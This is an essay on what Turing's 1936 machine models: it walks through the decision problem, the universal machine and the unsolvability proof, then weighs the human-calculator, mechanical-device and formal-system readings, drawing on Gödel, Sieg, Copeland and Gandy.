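# What a Turing machine is a model of, and whether the answer bears on computers thinking

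## What Turing defined in 1936, and three ways to read it

A Turing machine is an abstract device that follows fixed rules to read and write symbols on an unbounded tape and move along it. The British mathematician Alan Turing introduced it in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) to settle a question in mathematical logic, before electronic digital computers existed. The American logician Alonzo Church gave the device its present name in a review the following year. Computer scientists now treat it as one of the basic definitions of what a procedure can compute.

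Nobody seriously disputes the mathematics of the Turing machine, but people disagree about whether it models a person calculating by rote, a mechanical device, or a system of formal proof. Philosophers have drawn conclusions from Turing's work about whether computers can think and whether human minds are computers of some kind, and some of those conclusions depend on which of the three readings one accepts.

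### The decision problem

In 1928 the German mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem. It concerns first-order logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if" together with "for every" and "there is". A formula is provable in this logic when someone can derive it from the axioms, one step at a time, using only the stated rules. Hilbert and Ackermann wanted a method that would take any formula whatever and determine, in finitely many steps, whether it is provable. (Their own wording concerned validity, meaning truth under every interpretation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains, a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 makes the two versions equivalent.)

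They called this the main problem of mathematical logic, and they expected someone to solve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains that this hope was reasonable because logicians already had methods for parts of the logic. A truth table is enough for formulas without "for every" and "there is". It lists every way of assigning true and false to the simple sentences in the formula and shows whether the formula comes out true each time. In 1915, Leopold Löwenheim had dealt with formulas whose predicates apply to one thing at a time, such as "x is red", not relations like "x is larger than y".

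Answering "yes" to Hilbert and Ackermann's question only required producing a method and letting others check that it worked. People can see that the truth table is a method, for example, without a general theory of methods. A "no" is much harder to prove because it is a claim about every possible method, including those nobody has thought of yet, so the proof requires first defining what counts as a method. Turing learned of the problem in 1935 from lectures by the Cambridge mathematician Max Newman and spent about a year working alone on this definition.

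Logicians' term for the kind of method at issue is an *effective method*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four conditions that a method has to meet:

1. It consists of a finite number of exact instructions, each of which uses finitely many symbols.
2. It produces the result in a finite number of steps, if whoever carries it out makes no mistakes.
3. A human being could carry it out, at least in principle, with nothing but paper and pencil.
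4. It demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that person.

These conditions are good enough for recognising examples but too loose for a proof of impossibility, mostly because of the ban on insight. They don't specify how little an instruction must leave to the reader before following it takes no ingenuity. Turing needed to replace them with something a mathematician could reason about exactly.

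### The parts of the machine

Turing's replacement has a tape, which is a row of squares, each either blank or holding one symbol from a finite list. At any moment the machine scans exactly one square and is in one of finitely many internal states, which Turing called "m-configurations". Its *machine table* is a finite list of rules. Each rule covers one combination of state and scanned symbol, and specifies what to write on the square, whether to move one square left or right or stay put, and which state comes next.

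The state and the scanned symbol together determine what the machine does next. Turing called machines of this kind automatic. He also mentioned "choice machines", which stop at certain points until an outside operator makes an arbitrary choice, but he set them aside for most of the paper. An automatic machine retains information from earlier steps only in its current state or in marks on the tape.

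The tape has no end, although only finitely many squares carry a mark at any step. The table, however, has to be finite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* points out that an infinite table could contain the answer to every question in advance, with one rule for each digit of a number or each formula of logic. Any sequence would then count as computable, and the decision problem would become trivial.

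Turing's 1936 machines start on a blank tape and are supposed to run forever, printing an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. With a point in front, the sequence is a real number in binary notation. A number is computable if it differs by a whole number (possibly zero) from one that some machine prints in this way. A machine fails if it prints only finitely many digits, either because it gets stuck or because it goes on printing only other symbols. Turing called such a machine "circular" and a successful one "circle-free". The textbook convention, in which a machine starts with an input and halts with an answer, owes more to the logician Emil Post, who revised the definition in 1947.

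His first example prints 0 1 0 1 and so on, leaving every other square empty. With the states renamed q1 to q4, as Turing himself renames them later in the paper, the whole machine table is this:

| State | Scanned symbol | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | blank | 0 | right | q2 |
| q2 | blank | nothing | right | q3 |
| q3 | blank | 1 | right | q4 |
| q4 | blank | nothing | right | q1 |

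Suppose the machine starts in state q1 on the first square of a blank tape. Its first eight steps go as follows, with a dot for each square that it passes and leaves blank:

| Step | State | Square | Action | Tape so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q1 | 1 | write 0, move right | 0 |
| 2 | q2 | 2 | move right | 0 · |
| 3 | q3 | 3 | write 1, move right | 0 · 1 |
| 4 | q4 | 4 | move right | 0 · 1 · |
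| 5 | q1 | 5 | write 0, move right | 0 · 1 · 0 |
| 6 | q2 | 6 | move right | 0 · 1 · 0 · |
| 7 | q3 | 7 | write 1, move right | 0 · 1 · 0 · 1 |
| 8 | q4 | 8 | move right | 0 · 1 · 0 · 1 · |

After step 8 the machine is back in q1 on a blank square, as it was at the start and after step 4, so the cycle repeats forever. Its four rules determine every digit of the number it computes, which is 0.010101… in binary, or one third.

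Turing reserved the empty squares for rough notes, which a machine may erase, though it never erases the digits of the answer. His next example is a machine that prints 0 followed by ever longer runs of 1s, with a 0 after each run. It needs such notes to keep track of its place.

He also gave a shorter table for the 0 1 0 1 sequence, which allows more than one move per rule and needs only one state. On a blank square, the machine writes 0. On a 0, it moves two squares right and writes 1. On a 1, it moves two squares right and writes 0. The last digit on the tape now determines what the machine does next, as the four states did before. How one writes the table therefore partly determines what counts as the machine's internal condition and what counts as a mark on paper.

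### The universal machine

A machine table is a piece of text, and Turing showed how to convert any table into a whole number. He numbered the states and symbols, wrote each rule as a short string in a fixed alphabet of letters, and replaced each letter with a digit. The first rule of the table above becomes 313325311. The whole table becomes 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317, which Turing called a description number of the machine. One can therefore list all Turing machines in order of their numbers, and one can also put the description of one machine on the tape of another.

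The *universal Turing machine* uses this. It has one fixed table, but it prints the same sequence as any other machine M once someone has written M's table at the start of its tape. After that table on the tape, the universal machine records M's run as a series of snapshots, each containing the symbols on M's tape, the position of the scanned square and M's current state. To produce the next snapshot, it marks the state and scanned symbol in the latest one. It then searches M's table for the rule that begins with the same pair, comparing them letter by letter. If that rule prints a 0 or a 1, the universal machine prints the same digit. Then it copies the snapshot with the rule's changes and repeats these steps.

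All of this is comparing, marking and copying, and Turing wrote out the full table that does it. The universal machine needs no new parts for a new task, because tasks differ only in what is on the tape. That is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a bare-bones logical model of nearly every modern digital computer, with a memory for instructions and data and a control mechanism that carries out the instructions.

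### Questions that no machine can answer

Some machines are circle-free and print digits forever; others are circular and at some point print no more. Could there be a machine, call it D, that takes the description number of any machine and always determines correctly which of the two it is? Turing proved that there could not. The argument supposes that D exists and derives a contradiction:

1. Combine D with the universal machine to make a new machine, H. It works through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and applies D to each.
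2. If a number does not describe a circle-free machine, H moves on to the next number. If it does, and it is the r-th such number so far, H imitates the machine in question until that machine has printed its r-th digit. H then prints the same digit as its own r-th digit.
3. Every stage of this work comes to an end, because D always delivers an answer and a circle-free machine always gets to its r-th digit eventually. There are infinitely many circle-free machines, so H goes on printing digits forever. Hence H is circle-free.
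4. H has a description number too, say K. When H arrives at K, D has to classify it as circle-free. If K is the r-th such number, H must now find its own r-th digit by imitating H until the r-th digit appears. But the imitated H reaches K as well, and has to do the same thing by imitating H, and so on. The r-th digit never appears, and H is circular after all.
5. H cannot be both, so D does not exist.

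The diagonal argument gets its name from a table in which each row is the output of one circle-free machine. H prints the first digit of the first row, the second digit of the second row, and so on down the diagonal. In a better-known version, the machine prints the opposite digit each time, so its output differs from every row even though it ought to be one of them. Turing considered that version perfectly sound, but thought it might leave readers with a feeling that "there must be something wrong", so he preferred to show exactly where H gets stuck.

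Turing next shows that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine M ever prints a 0. Suppose such a machine, E, existed. We can define a series of variants of M, where the first prints some other mark in place of M's first 0, the second does so for the first two 0s, and so on. M prints infinitely many 0s exactly when M and all these variants each print at least one 0. With E, we could build a machine G that checks M and each variant in turn, and prints a 0 whenever it finds one that never prints a 0. Applying E to G would then determine whether M prints infinitely many 0s. The same method works for 1s. Since a circle-free machine is one that prints infinitely many 0s or infinitely many 1s, E would give us D, which is impossible.

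To connect this result to logic, Turing showed how to construct, for each machine M, a formula of first-order logic expressing that if a machine has M's table and starts with a blank tape, it prints a 0 at some point. He then proved that this formula is provable exactly when M does print a 0. A machine that could test any formula for provability could therefore determine, for every M, whether M ever prints a 0. No machine can do that, so no machine can solve the decision problem.

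Despite this result, a machine can list all the provable formulas one after another, as Turing noted, and any provable formula will eventually appear. But however long one waits, a formula's absence from the list so far doesn't show that it will never appear. Turing also stressed that his result is quite different from Gödel's 1931 theorem that certain systems contain statements they neither prove nor refute.

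### From "no machine" to "no method"

Hilbert and Ackermann wanted an effective method, but the proof so far concerns only machine tables. Turing explicitly acknowledged this gap, saying that one may treat "there is a general process" as equivalent to "there is a machine" only if one can justify the definition of "computable".

The *Church–Turing thesis* fills the gap. It is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person can calculate by an effective method. The converse is easy to show, since a person with enough paper can follow any machine table by hand without any insight. Church had reached the same negative answer to the decision problem a few months before Turing, using his own definition, which involves repeated substitution in formulas and does not mention machines. Turing added an appendix outlining a proof that the two definitions pick out the same sequences.

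That agreement is encouraging, but it does not prove the thesis, because one side of the thesis is an informal notion. Turing conceded that all arguments for it are bound to be, fundamentally, "appeals to intuition". His main argument analyses what a person does when calculating on squared paper. Post thought Church was wrong to present the claim as a definition. He considered it a working hypothesis, and thought that calling it a definition would blind people to "the need of its continual verification" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

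In 1936 a "computer" was a person. Businesses, governments and research institutions employed many thousands of people to do numerical work by rote, and Turing refers to "the computer" as "he". When Turing contended that the machine's operations include all those used in computing a number, he was making a claim about what human computers do. A modern reader may mistake it for a claim about electronics.

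### Three readings and two questions

None of the proofs above depends on what the machine represents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Turing machines, talk of a tape and a head aids intuition but plays no important role in the definition. Formally, a Turing machine consists of a finite set Q of states, a finite set Σ of symbols, a starting state, and a function from Q × Σ to Σ × {L, R} × Q, which takes each pair of state and symbol to a new symbol, a direction and a next state. One can picture the machine as a clerk, a teleprinter or a set of inference rules, but the choice matters only for conclusions about clerks, teleprinters or proofs.

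On the *human reading*, a Turing machine models a person calculating by rule. Turing's paper supports this directly by introducing the machine through a comparison with a man computing a number. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein put the point more bluntly: "These machines are humans who calculate." Shanker (2002) takes this remark as a starting point in *Wittgenstein's Remarks on the Foundations of AI*.

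On the *machine reading*, a Turing machine models what mechanical devices can compute. Church's review leaned towards this reading. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Turing shows, the review characterised computability in terms of any machine of finite size with working parts of finite size, and mentioned the human calculator as a particular case.

On the *formal-system reading*, the concept of a Turing machine makes precise what makes a system of proof formal, and so checkable by anyone. Gödel later used it this way. *"Surveyability" in Hilbert, Wittgenstein and Turing* (2023) traces through all three thinkers a related concern that people should be able to communicate and reproduce a proof with certainty.

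One could accept all three readings, but each needs a premise that the mathematics does not supply. To conclude that no person can do by rote what no Turing machine can do, one must assume that rote work never goes beyond what some machine table can do. To conclude that no device can do it either, one needs an assumption about physics. A conclusion about every system of checkable proof requires assuming that a Turing machine can check the proofs. Evidence for one of these assumptions need not support the others.

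Whether any of this bears on the mind depends on which question about the mind one is asking. Shanker distinguishes the philosophical question of whether machines can think, which opened Turing's famous 1950 paper, from the psychological question of whether thinkers compute. Shanker holds that Turing kept returning to the psychological question, and that the emphasis on the philosophical one is misplaced.

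Answering one of these questions does not answer the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with two claims, that some artificial computation is thought and that all thought is computation (*computationalism*). Some programs might think even if part of human thought is not computation. Conversely, all human thought might be computation of a special sort that no digital computer carries out.

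Shanker reads a lecture that Turing gave in 1947 as claiming that a mechanist view of the mind follows from the work of 1936, but other scholars reject that interpretation. The inference looks bad whether or not Turing made it, because the thesis concerns what one can achieve by following an effective method, not whether people follow one when they think. Piccinini's *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* accordingly argues that the Church–Turing thesis does nothing to support computationalism, which has to stand as an empirical hypothesis. Even reading the Turing machine as a model of a human calculator does not help computationalism much. The person Turing described in 1936 uses no insight while calculating, and a model of that person does not settle whether insight is more calculation of the same kind.

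## The case that a Turing machine models a person calculating

Turing defended his definition in section 9 of *On Computable Numbers* (1936), after he had described his machines in full. The defence is almost entirely about a person calculating with a pencil. He asks which processes are possible in computing a number, and argues that some machine table can reproduce all of them. Near the start of the paper, he had already said that the justification lies in the fact that "the human memory is necessarily limited". The human reading takes these remarks literally and holds that a Turing machine models a person calculating.

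Turing numbered three arguments. Argument II concerns provability in first-order logic. He also listed large classes of numbers that his machines can compute, including π, e and every real solution of a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. These examples support his case, but they can't rule out a number that a person could calculate and no machine could. In Arguments I and III, he tried to rule that out by examining what the person does.

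### What a person can do in one step

Someone who adds 47 and 38 on squared paper starts with the right-hand column, sees 7 and 8, writes 5 underneath and carries 1. In the next column they see 4 and 3, add the carried 1 and write 8. Each move depends only on the digits in view and the carry in the person's head. A column can hold 100 different pairs of digits and the carry is either 0 or 1, so 200 rules cover every full column. A few more rules deal with the end of the sum. A person who has memorised these rules can add numbers of any length without knowing what addition is.

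In Argument I, Turing treats all calculation by rule as similar to this, once it is broken into small enough steps. He first replaces the page with a tape, since he thinks the two dimensions of paper are not essential. He then limits what a step can include, and gives a reason for nearly every limit.

Turing allows only finitely many symbols. With infinitely many, some would differ so little that nobody could tell them apart. He makes this precise in a footnote by treating a symbol as a patch of ink in a unit square, and measuring the distance between two symbols by how much ink must move, and how far, to turn one into the other. Any infinite collection of symbols must then include pairs as close together as one likes. The restriction has little effect, because a person can always use a string of symbols in place of a new one, as we do when we write 17.

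However, a person can't take in a long string of symbols at once. Nobody can tell at a glance whether a row of sixteen 9s is the same as a row of fifteen. Turing therefore supposes that a person can observe at most a fixed number of squares, B, at one moment and must look again to see more.

The person's attention can also jump only a limited distance, L. Each newly observed square has to be within L squares of one that the person was already observing. Turing considers the objection that people can go straight to a distant place if it has a label, as readers do when a paper refers to a numbered theorem. He replies that this works only for short labels. A reader looking for Theorem 157767733443477 would have to compare the numbers figure by figure, perhaps ticking off the figures in pencil, so finding it would take many steps.

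In a single step, the person changes at most one symbol, which must be one they are observing. The symbols they observe and their "state of mind" determine what they do and which state of mind comes next. The number of states of mind that "need be taken into account" is finite, because otherwise some would be so similar that the person would confuse them. Turing again thinks the restriction is harmless, since the person can write more on the tape instead of using a more complicated state of mind. Children do this in addition when they write a carried 1 at the top of the next column.

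### From several squares to one

Turing next describes a machine that can do this person's work. It scans B squares at a time, shifts its view by up to L squares, and has one internal state for each of the person's states of mind.

The machine needs a rule for every combination of a state and an observation. If each of five visible squares can hold any of ten symbols, including the blank, there are 10^5 = 100,000 possible observations for each state. With 30 states, the table has three million rules. In general, n states, k symbols and B visible squares require n × k^B rules. Such a table would be impractical to write out, but the argument requires only that it be finite. It would still be finite for a person who could take in 50 squares at once, although each state would then need 10^50 rules. If any of the three quantities were infinite, the table could be infinite too, which Turing's definition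 does not allow.

An ordinary Turing machine scans one square at a time, so the last stage is to show that it can do the same work. Turing says only that the two kinds of machine "do not differ very essentially". The construction is easy if the five visible squares are next to each other. The ordinary machine reads them one by one and uses its internal state to record what it has read so far. It needs one state before it reads the first square, 10 after one square to distinguish the possible symbols, then 100, 1,000 and 10,000 after two, three and four squares. The ordinary machine therefore needs 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 states for each state of the original machine. When it scans the fifth square, it has all the information that the person had in one glance. With a finite number of further states, it can then go to the correct square, change the symbol and move to the next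 group of five.

The weakest step in the argument is replacing paper with tape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a complaint by the logician Robin Gandy, Turing's student and friend, that Turing argued this "much too briefly". Gandy thought it not totally obvious that a calculation in two or three dimensions keeps its "local" character on a tape. In column addition, for example, the 7 and the 8 are next to each other on the page. If the numbers are written one after the other on a tape, the digits of a column are as far apart as the numbers are long, so no fixed L is enough for all sums. A machine can still get the same total by marking its place and moving back and forth between the numbers, but it needs many steps to do what a person does at a glance.

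### The note of instructions

A sceptical reader may worry more about the states of mind. Turing pairs them with states of a machine, which he described in a French summary as arrangements of levers and wheels. Perhaps a human state of mind can do things that no such arrangement can.

Argument III avoids the comparison. A person who is calculating can always stop, forget all about the work, and come back to it later, as long as they leave a note explaining how to continue. Turing imagines someone who works in such a "desultory manner" that they never do more than one step at a sitting. Each note must then tell them how to carry out one step and how to write the next note. In the sum above, the note after the right-hand column might read: "Carry 1. Go to the next column on the left. Add the two digits and the carry, write the last digit of the total underneath, and leave a note like this one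 with the new carry."

The note and the symbols on the tape now fully specify how far the calculation has got. Turing joins them into a single string, the "state formula". He assumes that first-order logic can express how each state formula depends on the one before. If so, a machine can write down the formulas in order and compute the number.

Argument III doesn't rely on the person's memory of the calculation. Whoever comes back to the work has forgotten everything about it, so it could be a different person each time. The argument still assumes that the person can read a note and follow it, and that the notes leave nothing to the reader's judgement. The instruction "now think of a promising way to continue" would not determine the next state formula, so Turing's argument would not apply to it. Argument III is therefore persuasive about work done by rote, but it doesn't show that all mathematical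 work is of that kind.

The philosopher Jack Copeland, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Church–Turing thesis, gives another answer to the worry about levers. Even if human states of mind have remarkable powers, as long as only finitely many of them matter, a finite list can describe what the person does in each state, with lines of the form "if these symbols are in view, do this". In the example above, each list has 100,000 lines. Somebody can write all the lists on a machine's tape before it starts, and the machine can then look up each step, however the person's mind produces the behaviour.

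### Gandy, Sieg and the two conditions

Gandy claimed in 1980 that Turing's argument outlines a proof of the theorem that a Turing machine can compute whatever an abstract human being can calculate by working in a routine way. The logician Wilfried Sieg has developed this view in detail. In *Effective computation by humans and machines*, Shagrir (2002) calls it the Gandy–Sieg account and describes it as the dominant account of how Turing and Church understood computability in 1936.

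Sieg (2020), in *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)*, uses the word "computor" for a person who calculates mechanically, and condenses Turing's limits into two conditions:

- Boundedness (B): there is a fixed finite bound on how many configurations of symbols a computor can immediately recognise.
- Locality (L): a computor can change only configurations that they can immediately recognise.

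Sieg's letters differ slightly in meaning from Turing's. Turing's B is a limit on the number of squares a person can observe at once, whereas Sieg's condition limits the number of patterns a person can tell apart. For example, five squares that can each hold any of ten symbols allow 100,000 patterns.

Not every definition of computability from the 1930s meets these conditions. Gödel, for instance, had defined a class of functions by a system of equations, in which one calculates by substituting numerals for variables and equals for equals. Sieg points out that a single substitution may involve a numeral of any length, and no one can recognise an arbitrarily long numeral at a glance. In *On mind & Turing's machines*, Sieg (2006) describes Turing as shifting from steps that mean something in arithmetic to the symbol operations that carry them out. This may help explain why Turing persuaded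 people whom Church had not. Gödel called Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and seems to have accepted the thesis only after Turing's analysis appeared. Church himself wrote that Turing's definition had the more immediate intuitive appeal.

Sieg nevertheless thinks that the argument falls short of a proof of the thesis. Turing started from squared paper, although people might calculate with more general arrangements of symbols, and then dismissed its second dimension without argument. According to Sieg, Turing did rigorously establish that Turing machines can carry out the calculations of any computor who satisfies both conditions and works with symbols in a line. Sieg reports that this result extends to extremely general arrangements. He has also replaced the informal analysis with axioms, from which one can prove that a Turing machine can do the computor's work. Copeland replies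 to projects of this sort that the proof will convince only those who already accept the axioms as a correct account of effective calculation. The claim that they are correct is another unproved thesis, of much the same kind as Church's. This is probably unavoidable, because any such proof has to start from a description of what people do.

The historical evidence for the human reading is strong. In 1936 Emil Post independently published an analysis that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers substantially the same as Turing's. It contains no machine, only a "worker" who follows fixed directions along a row of boxes. The worker can check whether a box is marked, mark it, erase the mark, and move one box to the left or right. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing wrote that his machines can carry out every "rule of thumb" or "purely mechanical" process, and that a man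 with paper, pencil and rubber, under strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine. Wittgenstein's comment that Turing's machines are humans who calculate fits this evidence, although he drew more from the idea than Turing did.

Szabó (2017), in *Human and Machine Computation*, calls it "a clear misinterpretation" to read Turing's analysis as one of machine computability. The premises of argument I support this. Turing bases his limits on what people can recognise, and a machine need not have the same limits. A device could compare two rows of a million digits all at once if it had a separate part for each pair. Gandy saw that Turing's argument does not obviously cover such devices, and analysed them separately. But Szabó's claim is about what Turing was analysing in section 9. It leaves open whether Turing machines also describe what devices can do, because a definition can fit things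 its inventor did not have in mind.

### Where the limits come from

Turing appears to base his limits on facts about people, who forget things, can't count sixteen 9s at a glance, and confuse states of mind that are nearly alike. Sieg likewise appeals to the "evident limitation" of the computor's sensory apparatus, and Szabó to cognitive limitations. If the limits come from such facts, the Church–Turing thesis rests partly on psychology, and a discovery about the mind could in principle undermine it.

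Alternatively, the limits may be part of what "effective method" means. Copeland raises both possibilities in his encyclopedia entry and refers readers to *Turing versus Gödel on computability and the mind* (2013), a chapter he wrote with Oron Shagrir. *Intuition and Ingenuity* (2022) reports Shagrir's own view that a formal system is finite and mechanical by definition, so Turing's attempt to justify this by human weakness was unnecessary.

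One test of the two views is to imagine a woman who can look at any formula of first-order logic, however long, and know at once whether it is provable. She is always right but can't explain how she does it. If the limits are psychological facts, she is an exception to them, and Turing's argument does not apply to her. If they are part of the concept, she is not a counterexample to the thesis, because she has no effective method. The conditions on an effective method favour the conceptual view here, since they require exact instructions and exclude insight. Hilbert and Ackermann wanted a method, which her ability does not provide.

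The concept of an effective method does not by itself determine what counts as a single step, though. "Find the theorem with this number" is a short and exact instruction, but Turing counts it as many steps when the number is long, because people cannot take in a long number at a glance. The definition of an effective method also refers to a human being with paper and pencil. Probably the concept requires some limits, and familiar facts about people show which steps are small enough to need no further instructions. On this view, the thesis depends on very little psychology, and only on that of people following instructions.

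### Gödel's objection that the mind develops

Gödel thought that Turing had assumed much more. In a short 1972 note, which *Intuition and Ingenuity* quotes at length, he claimed to have found a philosophical error in Turing's argument. He thought Turing was trying to show that mental procedures cannot go beyond mechanical ones. Gödel wrote that Turing had ignored the fact that mind "is not static, but constantly developing". He argued that people understand abstract terms more precisely as they use them, and keep acquiring new ones. The number of distinguishable states of mind might therefore be finite at each stage but grow without limit as a procedure continues.

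Gödel's example was the search for new axioms of infinity, which are principles of set theory according to which infinite collections of some very large size exist. Mathematicians who understand the concept of a set well enough to accept one such axiom may come to see that a stronger one is also true. If there were a systematic way to continue this, it might be a finite procedure that no machine table could reproduce. Gödel admitted that nobody yet understood the process well enough to make it a well-defined procedure.

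The objection is surprising, because Gödel had praised Turing's definition of mechanical procedure as correct "beyond any doubt". One explanation, which the philosopher Judson Webb attributes to the logician Solomon Feferman, is that Gödel rejected argument I but accepted argument III, where notes replace states of mind. *Intuition and Ingenuity* calls this explanation artificial, since Turing himself called argument III a modification of argument I. Shagrir's simpler explanation is that Gödel accepted the analysis of mechanical procedures and rejected only the attempt to base it on the limits of the mind.

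Sieg replies that Gödel misread Turing's 1936 paper, which does not try to show that all mental procedures are mechanical. Carrying out a mechanical procedure does not expand anyone's understanding, and should not. Someone who came to understand addition better halfway through a sum, and changed the rules as a result, would no longer be following the original method. Turing's wording supports Sieg, because Turing limits only the number of states of mind that need to be taken into account in describing a calculation, so a person may have any number of others.

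The logician Stephen Kleene called Gödel's idea "pie in the sky". He objected that an algorithm's instructions must be fixed, and possible to communicate in full, before anyone begins, so a procedure that relies on concepts nobody has formed yet does not qualify. This objection is a good defence of Turing's definition, but *Intuition and Ingenuity* rightly points out that Gödel was asking whether people might have finite procedures of some other kind, not attacking the definition.

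The philosopher Hao Wang disputed that suggestion, arguing that growth in the number of states is not enough. A machine could modify itself so that at each stage it worked like a computer with the same states as the mind. The mind would go beyond such a machine only if it developed in an uncomputable way. Copeland (2008), in *The Mathematical Objection*, similarly asks whether idealised mathematicians with unlimited paper would produce a computable sequence of new proof methods over time. Turing said in 1947 that no machine can separate the provable formulas of a system from the unprovable ones, whereas a mathematician facing such a problem would "search around and find new methods of proof".

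So Gödel's objection doesn't undermine the human reading, but it does count against using section 9 to conclude that the mind is a computer. Gödel told Wang that Turing's argument, taken as an argument about the mind, would become valid with two added assumptions: that there is no mind separate from matter, and that the brain works basically like a digital computer. He considered the assumption about the brain very likely and the one about matter a prejudice of the time. Argument I includes neither as a premise, and they are most of what a computationalist would need to establish.

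### What the model leaves out

A Turing machine reproduces the marks a human computer makes, in order, and whatever the person must remember from one step to the next. It leaves out everything else about the person, including eating, breathing and sleeping, which Copeland mentions, as well as getting bored and perhaps wondering what the numbers are for. When an internal state of the machine corresponds to the thought "carry 1", it does so through its effect on the next step. Turing did not claim that being in this state is anything like having the thought, and the argument doesn't depend on that claim.

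In his later work, Turing distinguished sharply between calculation and intelligence. In his 1948 report, which Sieg quotes, he wrote that an infant's mind needs both discipline and initiative to become intelligent. His 1936 machines had only discipline. In 1950 he suggested that intelligent behaviour consists in a slight departure from "the completely disciplined behaviour involved in computation". He hoped to build machines that also had initiative, but this was a new project, and his 1936 paper gives no reason to expect it to succeed or to fail.

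Turing's argument shows that a digital computer can produce the same steps as a human computer doing a calculation. It doesn't show that the machine can do everything the person does, since a person can add up columns while thinking about something else. Even when the person concentrates on the sum, inferring that the machine thinks too requires the further premise that producing the steps is enough for thinking.

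It is also a mistake to infer the opposite, that a digital computer understands nothing because it only takes steps of calculation, none of which requires understanding. Human computers take the same steps and understand a great deal, so what a task requires of those who do it tells us little about what else they have. One can answer that a person's understanding comes from somewhere other than the steps, whereas the computer has nothing else. John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a person who follows rules for handling symbols without knowing what they mean, develops that answer. The answer depends on the claim that no arrangement of such steps, of any size or structure, could amount to understanding. That claim needs its own argument, because Turing's analysis concerns how small a single step has to be.

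## The case that a Turing machine models what machines can do

In the first paragraph of *On Computable Numbers*, Turing calls a number computable if "its decimal can be written down by a machine", and he does not mention human calculators. Corry (2017), in *Turing's Pre-War Analog Computers*, notes that Turing's French summary of the paper never mentions them either. Someone who read only these passages would probably accept the machine reading, on which Turing was defining what mechanical devices can compute.

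Many computer science textbooks also state the Church–Turing thesis without mentioning people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Harel's 1992 version, which covers any problem that a program in any programming language can solve. Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, went further in 1980, taking Church's thesis to be the claim that there is a most general kind of machine.

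### What Church and Turing meant by "machine"

Müller (2011), in *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, argues that Church and Turing had machines in mind. Calculating machines had existed for centuries, and Turing surely knew that someone might build a programmable one. In 1947 he told the London Mathematical Society that "rule of thumb" processes and machine processes had turned out to be the same. Müller adds that it would be odd if the decision problem were unsolvable for people but not for machines. He suspects that scholars restrict the Church-Turing thesis to people mainly to avoid attributing a false claim to Church and Turing.

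Copeland, in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, points to another remark in the same 1947 lecture, where Turing explained that by a "machine process" he meant one that the machines of his 1936 paper could carry out. On that definition, he was only restating the Church–Turing thesis and its converse. Gandy considered whether the limits in the 1936 paper apply to mechanical devices and wrote that "Turing does not claim this". Copeland knows of no text in which Turing or Church agrees that a Turing machine can compute whatever any machine can.

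Müller's point about the decision problem is also weaker than it looks, because a device that gave the right answers through an unexplained physical process would not be the method Hilbert and Ackermann wanted.

Church's 1937 review is better evidence for Müller, because in it Church refers to any machine of finite size. Corry observes that Turing never seems to have objected to this, or to similar remarks by Gödel. Corry also reports a suggestion by Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges that logicians of the time used "machine" loosely for any mechanical process. In 1936 no known device could calculate anything that a patient clerk could not, so perhaps Turing saw no need to separate the two questions.

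Whatever Turing meant, the claim that a Turing machine models what machines can do needs a separate argument. Newell's argument was that Turing, Church, Post and others had all arrived at the same class of functions. But they were all trying to define what a person can calculate by an effective method, so their agreement is evidence about people. Copeland uses the term "equivalence fallacy" for inferring a limit on machines from this agreement.

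### Gandy's argument from physics

Gandy gave a better argument in 1980. He distinguished the Church–Turing thesis from what he called *Thesis M*, the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a machine can. He defended Thesis M only for devices that are discrete, meaning they move in separate steps between distinct states, and deterministic, meaning each state fixes the next. As Sieg and John Byrnes explain in *An abstract model for parallel computations* (1999), Turing ultimately based his limits on human memory, whereas Gandy appealed to physics. He assumed that a device's parts cannot be smaller than some fixed size and that no effect travels faster than light.

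Gandy stated four principles in the language of set theory. Copeland and Shagrir (2007), in *Physical Computation*, give an informal version, which comes to this:

1. *Form of description.* A set of possible states and a rule that takes each state to the next are enough to describe the device.
2. *Limitation of hierarchy.* Each state consists of parts, which may have parts of their own, but there is a fixed limit on how complex this structure can be.
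3. *Unique reassembly.* The basic parts belong to a limited number of types, and each state is put together from them in a unique way.
4. *Local causation.* What happens to any part in one step depends only on a neighbourhood of limited size.

Local causation follows from the two physical assumptions. Suppose a device takes a step every billionth of a second and contains no part smaller than a cube one millimetre across. Light travels about 30 centimetres in that time, so at most about 110 million parts can affect any given part during one step, even if the device is the size of a planet. Since the parts come in finitely many types, only finitely many kinds of neighbourhood are possible, and a finite table can list what happens in each.

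These principles allow parallel working: Gandy's device can change any number of parts at once, whereas the clerk in Turing's analysis changes one symbol at a time. Suppose that, once a second, each lamp in a row of a million comes on if exactly one of its two neighbours was on, and otherwise goes off. A million lamps may change together, but the rule has only four cases, one for each combination of left and right neighbour. A Turing machine can produce the same result by working out each lamp's next state from the old row and writing the new row on a fresh part of the tape. It needs about two trillion steps to do one second's work, because it travels back and forth between the two rows for every lamp.

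Gandy had to cover harder cases than this in his proof, because any number of parts in his devices may act on the same region, for example by printing on the same stretch of tape. He proved that a Turing machine can compute any function computable by a device that satisfies the four principles.

This theorem supports a conclusion about machines only with the further premise that every discrete deterministic mechanical device satisfies the principles. Gandy admitted that this premise is false in Newtonian physics, which doesn't limit the length of a rigid rod or the speed of a messenger, so a distant part can affect a near one within a single step. Relativity rules out such rods and messengers. The machine reading, unlike the human reading, therefore depends on which physical theory is true.

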